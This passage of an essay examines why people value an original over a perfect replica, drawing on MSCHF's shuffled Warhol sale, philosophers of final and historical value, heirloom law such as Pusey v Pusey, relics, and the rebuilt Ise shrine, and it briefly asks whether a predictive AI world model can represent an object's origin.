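# Original and perfect replica: valuing a thing's origin when a world model keeps only what predicts the future

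## Originals, replicas and provenance

People often value a thing for where it came from as well as for what it is like. A collector wants the canvas that Vermeer painted, a granddaughter wants the ring her grandmother wore, and neither would accept a copy, even one that no expert could tell from the original. When the website Edge asked its contributors for "the last question", the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran submitted *Why should we prize the original object over a perfect replica?* Philosophers have argued over whether this preference makes sense, and psychologists have run experiments on who shows it and when. It also raises a problem for artificial intelligence, because many AI systems learn about the world by learning to predict what they will observe next, and an exact copy gives such a system nothing different to predict.

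### A Warhol among 999 copies

In October 2021 MSCHF (pronounced "mischief"), an art collective in Brooklyn, based a sale on this puzzle. It owned *Fairies*, an ink drawing by Andy Warhol of three nude figures with a skipping rope. According to Smithsonian magazine's *For Sale*, Christie's sold the drawing for $8,125 in 2016, and by 2021 it was worth about $20,000. The fashion site Highsnobiety reports that MSCHF gave its buyers documents showing it had paid nearly $20,000. CNN's *1,000 Warhol artworks are on sale for just $250 each* also gives $20,000, but The Art Newspaper and a law journal's blog post, Cardozo AELJ's *What is the Value of Art?* (2021), give the 2016 price. The drawing probably passed through a dealer after the Christie's sale, since Dazed names the seller as Hamilton-Selway Fine Art in Los Angeles.

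MSCHF scanned Andy Warhol's drawing *Fairies* and had a robot arm redraw its strokes 999 times in pen on matching paper. It then aged the copies with heat, light, pressure and moisture. Members also copied the Warhol Foundation's seal and the pencil notes by hand, according to *Art group seeks to 'destroy' Warhol work by mixing with 999 copies* (The Jakarta Post, 2021), an AFP report. They shuffled the original in with the copies, destroyed every record of which was which, and offered all 1,000 sheets for $250 each on 25 October 2021. All of them sold. Every sheet had a new title, "Possibly Real Copy Of 'Fairies' by Andy Warhol". Each buyer got two certificates of authenticity, one for *Fairies* by Andy Warhol and one for the retitled work by MSCHF, as Cultivating Culture (2021) reported.

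Nearly all of this rests on MSCHF's word. In an interview for *Would you take a 1 in 1,000 chance to own a real Warhol drawing?* (Brancaccio and Shin, 2021), the Warhol biographer Blake Gopnik repeatedly said that the collective "claims" to have bought the drawing, to have had a robot copy it, and not to know which sheet is which. He also thought the drawing dated from about 1958, not 1954 as MSCHF says.

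### What the $250 paid for

To a risk-neutral buyer, who values a gamble at its average payout, one chance in 1,000 of owning a $20,000 drawing is worth $20, or about $8 at the 2016 auction price. The $20 figure is generous because it assumes that the owner of the original could sell it as a Warhol. Kevin Wiesner, one of MSCHF's creative directors, told CNN that you would have to be "out of your mind" to believe a gallery that offered it as one. If nobody ever identifies the original, it will have the same resale price as the other 999 sheets.

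So at least $230 of the price went on something else. Gopnik called the Warhol a "semitrivial" object from before the artist became important, and suggested that a buyer might well prefer one of the copies as a piece of twenty-first-century conceptual art. This fits MSCHF's own description, since the collective regards the whole performance of copying and selling as a single work with 1,000 co-owners. Some buyers may just have wanted a humorous piece for their wall. Others may have been betting on its resale value, which was reasonable. When a sheet later came up for auction, Sotheby's catalogued it in *'Possibly Real Copy of Fairies' by Andy Warhol* as "Executed in 2021 or 1954" and estimated it at $1,000 to $2,000, four to eight times the issue price.

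A buyer may also have paid something for the chance that Warhol himself drew on her sheet, apart from its resale value. Whether she got what she wanted depends on what happened in the 1950s, even if she never finds out. The sale price alone cannot separate this motive from the others. A better test would be to replace the Warhol with another copy, tell buyers, and see how far the price fell. A fall of much more than $20 would suggest that buyers cared about the origin beyond its cash value, though some of the fall would come from the stunt being less interesting without a Warhol.

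MSCHF presented the project as an attack on an art world that cares more about authenticity than about how things look. Gopnik drew the opposite conclusion, that the project depends on the status of the original it mocks, since copying the label of a jam jar 999 times would have meant nothing. I think he is right, and that the same is true of any hoax that needs a famous victim, but his argument establishes only that people prefer originals. Neither it nor the thousand quick sales show whether they are right to.

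In 2024 MSCHF did it again, with a palm-sized wooden fish by Pablo Picasso called *Le Poisson*. Autre's *MSCHF Presents Art 2 @ Perrotin in Los Angeles* reports that the collective won the carving at a Christie's auction, and Perrotin's *Possibly Real Copy Of 'Poisson' By Pablo Picasso* gives its value as $45,000. MSCHF made 249 copies and hung all 250 fish together on a wall. Chikhoune (2024), in *Mschf Duplicates Picasso's 'Le Poisson' as Part of First L.A. Exhibition*, quotes Lukas Bentel, another of the founders, as saying that confidence of holding the real one is "destroyed by multiplication." The odds were better this time, since one chance in 250 of a $45,000 carving is worth $180 on average. A collector rich enough to buy all 250 fish would certainly own the Picasso but still could not tell which one it was.

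### Being the same and being alike

English uses "the same" for two different relations. Things are *qualitatively identical* when they are exactly alike, and *numerically identical* when they are one and the same thing. If MSCHF's robot did its work flawlessly, the 1,000 sheets are qualitatively identical, but they are still 1,000 separate sheets. The sheet that Warhol drew on is numerically identical to the sheet that MSCHF scanned, but not qualitatively identical, because by 2021 the paper had aged and somebody had added a seal and some pencil notes.

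Numerical identity is sometimes harder to trace. MSCHF also made a work about the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. *Viral Pranksters MSCHF Secretly Replaced a Sink at the Met Museum* (Boucher, 2024) reports that the collective secretly swapped the handles, water lines and other parts of a bathroom sink at the Metropolitan Museum in New York. The group then reassembled the old parts in a Los Angeles gallery, with clear plastic in place of the porcelain basin, which stayed at the Met. Someone could know every detail of the swap and still be unsure which sink is the museum's old one. The shuffled Warhol is a simpler case, because Warhol drew on exactly one whole sheet and the only thing we don't know is which one.

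The weight of the paper, the position of each line and the chemistry of the ink are *intrinsic properties* of a sheet. They concern the sheet itself, and an atom-for-atom duplicate would share them. Having been drawn by Warhol is a *historical property*, a fact about the sheet's past, which a duplicate would lack however carefully it was made. History does leave intrinsic marks, such as yellowed paper, and people infer the history from the marks. MSCHF exploited this by artificially ageing sheets from 2021 to look decades old.

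The *original* is the particular thing that has the history people care about. A *perfect replica* is a different thing that matches the original in every present property within the object itself. This definition leaves out location and paperwork because requiring them to match would rule out perfect replicas. No replica can be in the same place as its original at the same moment, or share its entry in an owner's inventory.

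A *forgery* is a thing that someone presents with a false account of its origin. It need not copy anything. A forger who invents a new picture in Warhol's manner and signs Warhol's name has made a forgery with no original behind it. Nor does a replica have to be a forgery. MSCHF named its project the Museum of Forgeries, but it told buyers what it had done, and Perrotin jokes on its page that without this disclosure MSCHF's members might be in "orange jumpsuits". The 999 robot drawings are therefore replicas, not forgeries. One of them would become a forgery if its owner threw away the MSCHF certificate and showed a customer only the certificate for a Warhol.

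designboom's *MSCHF is selling $250 andy warhol's* quotes MSCHF's website, which describes provenance as "a record of ownership, appearances, and sales". This confuses two things that the shuffle separated. A thing's *provenance* is its history of making, ownership and contact, while a record is evidence of that history and can be lost without changing it. On these definitions, MSCHF was wrong to declare that burying "a needle in a needlestack" had turned the original into one more forgery. A sheet in somebody's flat still has the provenance it had in 2020, with one odd recent episode added, but MSCHF destroyed everyone's ability to say which sheet that is. Wiesner was more careful when he told AFP that the aim was to break down the "chain of trust".

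An object's provenance can be weak even before anyone breaks the chain. The Mikeshouts blog post *Possibly Real Copy Of 'Poisson' By Pablo Picasso by MSCHF* repeats a story, which it describes as unverified, that Picasso made the wooden fish as a holiday bonus for his housekeeper. Whoever bought the original therefore has a carving whose early provenance is partly hearsay.

### Perfect relative to a set of tests

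A replica is perfect relative to a set of tests when every test gives the same result for the replica as for the original. MSCHF's copies were good, and they presumably pass the test of being looked at on a living-room wall. The collective also tried to make them pass a harder test. Smithsonian magazine reports that it put the sheets through its degradation process to thwart chemical analysis.

It did not claim that its copies would pass every test. Wiesner conceded to CNN that an expert might still find the original, and he told AFP that a conservator who could inspect all the drawings side by side would eventually do so. He thought this unlikely, and the sale made it even less likely by scattering the sheets among their buyers. A conservator comparing the original with one copy might notice a difference in the flow of the ink and still not know which sheet came first. With all 1,000, she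 can look for the one hand-drawn sheet that differs from the 999 made by the same machine.

Each added test can only make a perfect replica harder to achieve. A copy that passes every method available today may fail one that nobody has invented yet. Experts can also disagree over a result, as they do in a Cardozo AELJ hypothetical in which buyers make rival claims to own the true Warhol. A claim that two things are indistinguishable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is comparing them, with which instruments, and what else is available for comparison.

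Philosophers usually imagine a replica that no test on the object could distinguish from the original. No workshop can make such a replica of a drawing, but imagining one is useful because it removes an easy explanation for preferring the original. A collector who turns down one of MSCHF's copies may suspect a flaw she has not spotted, or fear that a future laboratory will find one and ruin the price. If she still wants the original when there is no flaw to find, she must care about the origin itself or something else outside the object. These tests cover only the object, so a packing list or a witness could still settle which sheet was which. That is why MSCHF had to destroy its records as well as copy the drawing.

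### Models that predict

Someone building an AI system that respects a preference for originals needs a few terms from AI research. An *agent* is anything that acts and receives observations, whether a person or a program. Its *world model* is its internal model of how observations follow from its actions. For example, a woman who knows that her shower runs cold for half a minute after she opens the tap has a small world model of her bathroom.

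An agent's *history*, in the formal sense, is the sequence of actions and observations it has had. A cook's history this evening might consist of filling the pot, seeing the water boil, adding the pasta and hearing the timer. When people talk about a painting's history, they usually mean its provenance. Warhol's work on *Fairies* belongs to the provenance of one sheet of paper, but it isn't part of any buyer's history in the formal sense, because the buyers weren't there to see it. Each of the 1,000 buyers placed an order, received a parcel and looked at the drawing, so their histories are much alike in these respects.

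A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses although nobody observes it directly, like the charge left in a torch battery. The owner sees only the beam, but she can explain why it dims and predict when it will fail by supposing that the battery has a charge that runs down. In MSCHF's sale, which of the 1,000 sheets is the Warhol is also a latent variable, but it is far less useful for prediction. Knowing it would improve a forecast only if something that depends on it could still happen, such as the conservator's inspection. If nothing like that can happen, a history in which a packer saw the Warhol go into envelope 12 is *predictively equivalent* to one in which she saw it go into envelope 700, meaning that both give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever she does next.

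A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses the option with the highest average. Say a family scores a week by the sea at 10, a week in the mountains at 7 and a week at home at 2. It should choose the mountains over a coin toss between the sea and home, because the toss averages 6. The risk-neutral buyer of a possible Warhol has a utility function that counts only dollars. A buyer who cares about origin gives a higher number to the outcome in which her sheet came from Warhol's hand than to the one in which it didn't, even if the two would look the same to her for the rest of her life.

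Her case raises two questions. Does it make sense to value an object's origin when the object itself is no different from its replica? And if an agent's world model exists only to predict what the agent will observe, can the model represent that origin at all?

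## Heirlooms and relics: valuing a thing for its history

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers had a standard reason to doubt that an object's origin could matter for its own sake. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) and in later essays that what a thing is worth for its own sake depends only on its intrinsic properties. Philosophers now call this kind of worth *final value*, as opposed to instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else. A hammer has instrumental value because it drives nails. Pleasure is a common example of final value, since people reasonably want it even when it leads to nothing further. Moore's test was to imagine the thing existing entirely alone and ask whether it would still be good. A ring imagined this way has no connection to the grandmother who wore it, so by Moore's test that connection cannot add to the ring's final value.

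Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, report that for Moore the meaning of intrinsic value implied that anything exactly like a valuable thing must be valuable to the same degree. On that view, a perfect replica of the grandmother's ring would be worth just as much for its own sake as the ring. If the granddaughter refuses to swap, either she wants the ring for something it does for her or she is making a mistake.

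### The pen and the dress

In 1983, Christine Korsgaard separated two distinctions that Moore had treated as one. As Langton (2007) explains, the distinction between ends and means concerns how people value things, while the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value concerns how things have their value. If these distinctions are separate, a thing might be valuable for its own sake because of something outside it. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. People who want one would not trade it for a warmer plastic parka, so they don't want it merely to keep out the cold. But nobody would care about coats if humans didn't feel the cold, which is a fact about humans rather than about the coat.

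Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree with Korsgaard's conclusion but think that much of her argument for it fails. She says that the source of a thing's value may lie in our desires, but "source" could mean either whatever confers the value or the features that make the thing worth valuing. They compare this to chess, in which human conventions determine which moves are legal, but a particular move is legal because of the position on the board. In the same way, my desire might confer value on a coat that I want entirely for its softness, and Moore could accept that. To refute him, we need an object whose relations to other things make it worth valuing.

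In 1998, Shelly Kagan gave the example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen has long since served its purpose, but Kagan suggests that the world is richer for its existence and that we could reasonably value it for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the examples of Napoleon's hat, a gun from the battle of Verdun, and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana.

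People value real dresses for their history too. In *Conserving Performance, Performing Conservation*, Pelta Feldman (2023) describes how Kim Kardashian wore a 60-year-old dress of Marilyn Monroe's to a gala at the Metropolitan Museum in May 2022, hoping to take on some of Monroe's glamour. Kardashian climbed the museum steps in the original, then changed into a replica for the rest of the evening. The replica would have been good enough for photographs throughout.

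With a perfect replica added, the argument against Moore has three premises:

1. Lincoln's pen has final value.
2. A perfect replica of the pen, which Lincoln never touched, lacks that value.
3. The pen and its perfect replica have the same intrinsic properties.

It follows that the pen's final value does not depend only on its intrinsic properties. The third premise is true by definition. The second is hard to resist for anyone who accepts the first, since otherwise a factory could make thousands of perfect replicas, each with the same final value as the pen in the museum. Most of the disagreement is therefore over whether the pen has final value at all.

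### Whether the value belongs to the object

One could argue that people don't value the pen for its own sake, but only as a means to a link with Lincoln. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that a wish for such a link may explain how someone came to care about Diana's dress, but they deny that this makes the caring instrumental. They compare the dress to John O'Neill's example of a wilderness that people value because no human being has touched it. We could think such a place valuable even if none of us could ever visit it, so its value can't consist in putting us in touch with anything.

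Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, has a more ambitious objection. On Kagan's own account, the pen has final value because it was once useful, and it was useful because ending slavery was good. "Because" is transitive, so the pen is valuable because something else is. But final value was supposed to exclude value derived from something else. The argument also applies to Diana's dress, whose value would be different if she had been a villain. Tucker gets the same result with three definitions of final value. He concludes that the pen and the dress have *sentimental value*, which is neither instrumental nor final. It is a capacity to stir feelings, and a thing has it only for the people whose feelings it stirs. He admits that the argument may not apply to the untouched wilderness.

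But a person can care about one thing because of another and still care about it for its own sake. A man may come to love his stepdaughter because he loves her mother, but he then loves the girl herself. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, distinguishes the *focus* of valuing from its *basis*. Here the focus is the pen and the basis is what Lincoln did with it. Tucker's definition of sentimental value, roughly stated, also has an odd implication for replicas. If a thief swapped the pen for a perfect copy and nobody noticed, the copy would stir visitors just as the pen did, and so would have the same sentimental value. Yet most visitors would say that the thief had cheated them. Tucker could reply that feelings count only when they rest on true beliefs about the object, but then its history is again among the things that give it value.

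A defender of Moore can also accept that there is final value here but attribute it to a fact or state of affairs instead of the pen, such as *the pen with which Lincoln signed the Proclamation exists*. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this the reduction manoeuvre. Lincoln is external to the pen, but the fact includes him, so the value rests on the internal features of its bearer, as Moore required.

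They think this gets the explanation backwards, because if the existence of the wilderness is good, it is good because the wilderness is. It is also hard to say which fact is supposed to be valuable. We may think that nobody should destroy Diana's dress without thinking that the world is better for containing it. Ingmar Persson suggested to them that the valuable fact is that the dress belonged to Diana, but it would be strange to rejoice at that fact. They trace the wish to reduce the value of things to the value of facts to the assumption that responding to value always means preferring or promoting something, since we prefer and promote states of affairs. But people also respond to value by cherishing and protecting objects.

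I would not put much weight on whether the value belongs to the pen or to a fact about the pen, because the collector gets everything she wanted either way. If the museum throws away Lincoln's pen and displays a perfect replica, the fact no longer holds and the value is lost. Moore's principle survives, but only because the thing that has the value now includes the pen's history. A defender of the replica would have to go further and argue that neither the pen nor any fact about it has value beyond its uses.

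### Whether being one of a kind is enough

Another explanation for preferring the original is that there is only one. In 1965 Monroe Beardsley discussed misprinted stamps, which collectors prize for being rare. A stamp's rarity depends on what other stamps exist, so if rarity gives it final value, Moore is wrong again. According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, Beardsley hesitated to draw this conclusion because the Post Office could remove the value by printing a few hundred million more, without altering the stamp. They reply that his objection begs the question by assuming that final value must depend on what the stamp is like in itself.

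Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, argues that uniqueness doesn't explain a thing's value. A toothbrush that leaves the factory twisted like a corkscrew is unique but worthless. Beardsley and Kagan allow for this by saying that uniqueness only enhances value that a thing already has. But if uniqueness adds value, and we have some reason to bring about more value, then we have some reason to destroy all but one of the roughly 650 surviving Stradivarius violins to make the last one unique. Bradford thinks we have no such reason. A defender could say that uniqueness adds so little value that nobody notices the reason. But then uniqueness can't explain why people would go to far greater lengths to protect the last Stradivarius than to protect any one of 650.

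A simpler objection here is that once a perfect replica exists, neither it nor the original is one of a kind in the way the stamp was. If the collector still wants the original, her reason can't be that it has no double.

### What makes a thing irreplaceable

For Matthes, an object is irreplaceable in a meaningful sense if and only if no substitute would be valuable *in the same way*. A stolen umbrella is replaceable, because another umbrella is exactly what you want. The definition doesn't measure how much a thing matters. In 1944 the writer Harold Nicolson declared that he would save St Mark's in Venice even if it meant his sons' deaths, on the principle that the irreplaceable is more important than the replaceable. Matthes finds this distasteful, not least because it implies that sons are replaceable.

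A thing's history makes it irreplaceable only if it gives the thing a value that nothing else has. Having its own history isn't enough, since everything has one. If your great-grandmother's things matter to you because they belonged to her, her thimble may do as well as her spoon. Matthes borrows a case about Jimi Hendrix's guitars from the philosopher Christopher Grau. Someone who wants a guitar that Hendrix played could accept any of them, while someone who wants the one he played at Woodstock could accept only that one. American presidents have long used the fact that many objects can share a history by signing a bill with many pens and giving them away as gifts. Lyndon Johnson used more than seventy on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and each recipient got a pen with much the same historical connection as the others.

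A thing can be valuable for its history and still be replaceable. Matthes imagines a world in which solid objects sometimes split like cells. As you admire your grandfather's ring, it splits into two rings that share its history. You would have no reason to prefer one to the other, but you would still value each for having been his. Conversely, the last umbrella on earth would be irreplaceable, but people would value it for keeping off the rain.

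On his account, historical value offers a connection with the past that we cannot get in any other way. We can't visit the eighteenth century, but the desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence has been there. A stranger's ring gives you no such connection with your father, even if you can't tell it apart from his.

Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, holds that a thing has irreplaceable value when its value rests on properties that nothing new can have. A new object can be red, but it can't be painted by Michelangelo, because he is dead. Bradford calls such properties *unreinstantiable*. This view could make the list of basic goods endless, with one entry for Michelangelo's paintings and another for Fred Astaire's tap shoes. She avoids this by explaining the value of these properties through more general ones. Having been made in the seventeenth century makes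 a chair antique, and being antique, which many things can be, makes it good.

She and Matthes therefore disagree about Andy Warhol's silkscreens. Matthes says that if two prints from one series are valuable in the same way, neither is irreplaceable, because you could accept one in exchange for the other. Bradford replies that this shows only that your collection can recover. She says that if one print burns, the world loses something nobody can make again, even if the other survives. A perfect replica is no substitute on either view, because Warhol didn't make it.

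Bradford adds that the reasons to protect such things grow steeply as their number falls. Only as an illustration, she sketches a curve in which the strength of the reason to protect each one is 100 divided by the number left. That gives about 0.15 for each of 650 violins and 100 for the last one. Taken literally, the formula has the odd consequence that the reasons to protect the individual violins add up to 100 however many survive.

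### Keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen kept the same eraser throughout his academic career. He said he would hate to lose it even if he could have another of the same dingy colour and worn shape: "I want my eraser, with its history." He called this *personal valuing* because it depended on his own relation to the object. He also argued, in *Rescuing Conservatism*, that everyone has a reason to keep an existing thing that has intrinsic value, even when they could replace it with something better.

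Cohen's argument is about respect for the thing that bears value. If you melt down a fine statue to make a slightly finer one, you treat the old statue as a mere container for beauty. He thought this a mistake, because the statue itself was worth caring about, as well as its beauty. He didn't claim that the reason to keep things always outweighs other reasons. Someone can believe it was right to demolish a building for the sake of the greatest building ever, and still feel distraught at losing the old one.

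Matthes doubts that Cohen has explained anything. If a child steals the wild flowers you have just picked from a field, you pick another handful without regret, though each stolen flower was beautiful in itself. And if being a particular bearer of value matters so much, it is unclear why this should apply only to bearers of intrinsic value and not to useful things such as umbrellas.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three versions of the view. *Existential conservatism* is Cohen's version, adjusted to cover Diana's dress. It holds that if an existing thing is valuable for more than its uses, we have reason to preserve it. This goes too far, since it implies that we have reason to preserve chalk drawings on the pavement and to keep a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. It also gives the wrong answer when the original is already lost. Suppose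 scholars discover that what they took for the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is the work of the medieval philosopher Averroes. Nebel thinks they would have reason to destroy it if doing so would bring Aristotle's book back, but Cohen's principle gives them reason only to preserve the existing book.

*Attitudinal conservatism*, which Nebel finds in Samuel Scheffler, says that if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it. This explains our bias toward what we have, since nobody is attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. Old attachments can also give us a reason to recover what we lost. But the view doesn't explain why we have reason to preserve things we don't value. Nebel doesn't value opera or your children, yet still has reason not to let either perish. A distant planet might also deserve protection even though nobody has seen it.

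Nebel's own proposal is *object-affecting conservatism*, the view that some things are worth caring about for their own sakes and can fare well or badly. We have reason to preserve such a thing when and because doing so is good for it. Destroying a sculpture is bad for the sculpture, and making a new one does not undo that, just as having another child does not compensate the first for dying. Fading may not harm a pavement drawing that was meant to fade. Many readers will find it harder to believe that a sculpture can fare badly than to accept the intuition this was meant to explain. Nebel acknowledges this and says that those who reject the idea could limit the principle to people and other sentient beings.

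These versions all give reasons against destroying one thing to make way for another, rather than reasons to value a thing's origin. If the ring and its perfect replica both exist and are in good condition, the existential and object-affecting versions give a reason to keep each of them. Cohen's general principle, unlike his remark about the eraser, applies even to a picture that somebody painted five minutes ago. We need the granddaughter's attachment to explain why she reaches for one ring, and the ring's history to explain why that attachment should not simply pass to the copy.

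### The horn of the Puseys

A granddaughter has reasons to care about her grandmother's ring that nobody else has. Bradford gives the example of a four-year-old's drawing on the refrigerator door. A visitor who takes care not to spill coffee on it does so for the parent's sake, not the drawing's. In his dissertation, *Engaging with the Past*, Matthes (2013) draws the boundary according to who may appropriately engage with a thing. Anyone may engage with the pyramids, but only a few people have reason to engage with a family heirloom. Tucker's account fits heirlooms best, since he holds that final value must be impartial, and an heirloom's value is not. But calling the value sentimental doesn't make a substitute any more acceptable to the family.

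English judges had to decide how to treat this kind of value. An owner who sued at common law over wrongly kept goods often got only money, because in an action called detinue the defendant could either return the thing or pay what it was worth. The Court of Chancery, which applied a separate body of rules called equity, could order the defendant to hand over the object itself.

In *Pusey v Pusey* (1684), the early case that lawyers remember, an heir sued for an ox horn. By tradition, King Canute had granted the Pusey family's land to an ancestor and given the horn as a token of title. The heir said the horn had gone with the estate for longer than anyone could remember. His opponent objected that he had not claimed it under a will or described it as an heirloom. The Lord Keeper, who presided over the court, overruled the objection and thought that the heir was entitled to the horn if the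 family held its land by it. The brief report records only a preliminary ruling, but later judges cited the case as authority for ordering a defendant to return a particular thing.

The courts extended it to other objects. In *Duke of Somerset v Cookson* (1735), the court supported the Duke's attempt to recover an ancient silver altar with a Greek inscription from a goldsmith. *Fells v Read* (1796) concerned a club's silver tobacco box. Lord Loughborough observed in that case that a jury might not give twopence for the horn or the altar beyond their weight, so damages would fail the people who had lost most. By contrast, in 1927 a judge treated a set of Hepplewhite chairs as ordinary articles of commerce and awarded only money. The question in these cases is close to Matthes's, namely whether anything the claimant could buy with the damages would be good in the same way. It was enough that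 the Puseys reasonably cared about the horn, whether or not the judges did.

The horn's early provenance is doubtful. Its silver-gilt mounts date from the fifteenth century, some four hundred years after Canute's death, and the inscription on them, in which the king announces his gift, is in English of about the same period. If the story is false, the horn is not an authentic royal gift, but it is still an authentic heirloom, because generations of Puseys kept it. Thomas (2021), in *Authenticity and Contact Value*, gives the general rule that a thing is authentic only in some respect. He adds that authenticity creates no value by itself, but confirms that an object has the property people care about, as when we learn that a typewriter really was Hemingway's. Whether the Puseys would have minded if the story were false depends on whether they valued the horn as a royal gift or as an heirloom,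 and they may never have had to decide.

### Relics and the passing on of origin

A *relic* is a saint's body, a part of it, or something that was in contact with it. A relic is supposed to be valuable to every believer, and its value depends heavily on its origin, because a saint's finger bone looks like anyone else's. Medieval churches attached parchment labels naming the saint and sealed relics in containers. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council forbade the public veneration of newly found relics without the pope's approval. These measures protected the record of a relic's origin, but that record could be wrong from the start. In the twelfth century, the abbot Guibert of Nogent complained that two churches each claimed to have the head of John the Baptist.

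People also stole relics. Venetian merchants smuggled what they believed to be the body of St Mark out of Alexandria in 828, and later in the century a monk from Conques is supposed to have spent years in a religious community at Agen, earning its trust, before stealing the remains of St Faith. A community content with a replica would have had no need to steal. Theft complicated a relic's provenance, because the receiving church had to persuade pilgrims that the relic was real while explaining how it had acquired it. Monks wrote accounts of the thefts to do both. They also argued that a powerful saint could have prevented the theft, and so must have wanted to move.

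Calvin joked in 1543 that the surviving pieces of the True Cross would fill a ship. In 1870 the French architect Charles Rohault de Fleury added up the fragments he could trace and got about 4 million cubic millimetres, compared with the 178 million he estimated for a whole cross. This answers Calvin about the amount of wood, but it doesn't show that any of the fragments are genuine.

Bones and splinters are limited in supply, but new relics can be made by contact. In 594 the Byzantine empress Constantina asked Pope Gregory the Great for the head of St Paul. He refused, explaining that the custom in Rome was to place a cloth in a box near the saint's body and send that instead. Such a cloth is a *contact relic*. His contemporary Gregory of Tours reported that pilgrims weighed a cloth, lowered it to St Peter's tomb, and, if their faith was strong, drew it up heavier than before. Without the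 miracle, the cloth would be indistinguishable from one that had stayed in the pilgrim's bag.

The philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer describes touch as having "a kind of transitivity", because touching a thing brings us into remote contact with others who touched it. Psychologists study this idea under the name "contagion". Thomas bases a theory of *contact value* on it. An object has contact value for someone if it connects her to something she wants to be connected to, whether by cause, by purpose or as a symbol. Contact through a chain of causes weakens as the chain gets longer. Catholic custom likewise recognises cloths that have touched a saint's body or belongings as relics, but usually not cloths that have touched only those cloths.

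Contact relics show, without an example involving splitting rings, that a thing can be valued for its history and still be replaceable. A pilgrim values her cloth because it touched the tomb of St Peter, and an identical cloth that never went near the tomb would not have that value. But if she loses hers, she can go back and make another. No new work can be painted by Michelangelo, but new cloths can touch the tomb for as long as it exists and pilgrims are allowed near it.

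Contact with the original can even give people a reason to value a replica for its history. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, artists painted copies of the Shroud of Turin, the linen cloth that many Catholics believe wrapped the body of Christ, and clergy laid some of the copies on the original. This gave those copies a physical link to the Shroud. By this standard, MSCHF's shuffling turned the copies that lay next to the Warhol into contact relics. But the value of such a link depends on the original's own history. In 1988 three laboratories dated the Shroud's linen to between 1260 and 1390. If they were right, touching the Shroud linked the copies to nothing older than the Middle Ages.

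### A shrine that is always new

The idea of an heirloom or relic assumes that people care about a particular piece of matter. At the Grand Shrine of Ise in Japan, builders put up new shrine buildings beside the old ones every twenty years, then take the old ones down. The practice began in 690 by the traditional date, and the sixty-second rebuilding was in 2013. The new buildings follow the old design in fresh cypress, and craftsmen also remake the shrine's treasures. Worshippers regard the result as the same shrine. If identity lies in form, a perfect replica seems able to take the original's place, as the new buildings do at Ise.

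The Ise building of 2013 has its standing because craftsmen made it at Ise, according to the rite, as successor to the building next door. A perfect copy in a theme park would lack that history and would be only a replica. The sacred mirror that embodies the sun goddess is moved from the old hall to the new one rather than remade. Timber from the old buildings goes to other shrines around Japan, which value it partly for where it has been.

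Cohen's principle handles this badly, since it counts every dismantling as the loss of an existing valuable thing. Nebel's does better if renewal is good for the shrine, as it plausibly is. A break in the practice would be bad for it, and civil wars did interrupt the rebuilding of the main halls for more than a century, until 1585. A critic could call the present shrine a very faithful revival. The shrine's defenders can argue from provenance by pointing to its priests, its records and its unbroken worship.

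The court's remedy made sense because the Puseys' custom was to keep one horn. If the family had instead carved a new horn in each generation and given the old one away, an opponent who kept last century's horn would have done them little harm, and the cost of a fresh ox horn and a craftsman's time would have been fair compensation. Bones cannot be replaced in this way, since a newly carved finger is not St Paul's. Contact relics are closer to Ise, because in both cases a new object gets its standing from an older one through an accepted procedure. Thomas discusses an intermediate case at Aksum in Ethiopia, where worshippers use a surrogate for the Ark of the Covenant while the original is said to lie locked away. The surrogate, though it is not the Ark, has become a genuine object of veneration through long use.

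Conservation officials faced the same question in the 1990s. The World Heritage guidelines then tested a monument's authenticity by its design, material, workmanship and setting. Japan, which joined the World Heritage Convention in 1992, had many timber temples that carpenters had repeatedly dismantled and repaired with new wood. In November 1994, 45 experts from 28 countries met at Nara and agreed on the *Nara Document on Authenticity*. The document rejected fixed criteria because judgements about heritage differ between cultures. Its list of relevant evidence included materials and form, but also use, traditions, techniques, location and "spirit and feeling". It also put great weight on the credibility of the information about a site.

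The Nara Document's list is so long that it can't settle by itself whether a rebuilt monument is the original, a successor or a copy. As Thomas points out, every object is authentic in some respect, since even a forgery is authentically a forgery. After ISIS destroyed the ancient arch at Palmyra in Syria, a team made a replica, and Thomas remarks that such reconstructions lack some value that the originals had. The replica arch and the newest hall at Ise both repeat an old form in new material. But the carpenters at Ise had the previous hall standing next door and repeated what their predecessors had done there twenty years before, while the makers of the arch worked from photographs of something that no longer existed.

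## Perfect forgeries and the value of the genuine in art

A replica has a better claim to equal the original in art than among heirlooms and relics, because painters make pictures for people to look at. A pilgrim doesn't treasure her strip of cloth for its weave, but if people love a painting for the way it looks, another that looks exactly the same should please them just as much.

A *perfect forgery* is a perfect replica that someone passes off as the original. It raises a puzzle because three plausible claims about it can't all be true:

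1. A picture's value as art depends only on what people can perceive by looking at it.
2. Nobody can tell a perfect forgery from its original by looking.
3. A perfect forgery is worth less as art than its original.

One reply is that the forgery is as good a work of art as the original, and that people prefer the original because of history, sentiment or snobbery. Another is that a picture's value depends on what the painter did as well as on how it looks. A subtler reply is that knowledge changes how things look, so two pictures can look different to someone who could not tell them apart in a test. These replies are hard to judge while a laboratory might still find a difference between the pictures, so the proper case for judging each one is a replica that no test on the two objects will ever distinguish from the original.

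### The Vermeers of Han van Meegeren

Most of the philosophers who took up the puzzle had in mind Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whose own work the critics dismissed. According to Dutton's *Artistic Crimes*, he decided to forge a Vermeer, let the critics praise it, and then reveal that it was his. They would have to admit either that they made mistakes or that he belonged with Vermeer among the masters. He used badger-hair brushes so that no modern bristle would be left in the paint, ground his own lapis lazuli, collected old canvases, and perfected a way of producing the fine cracks that old paint develops.

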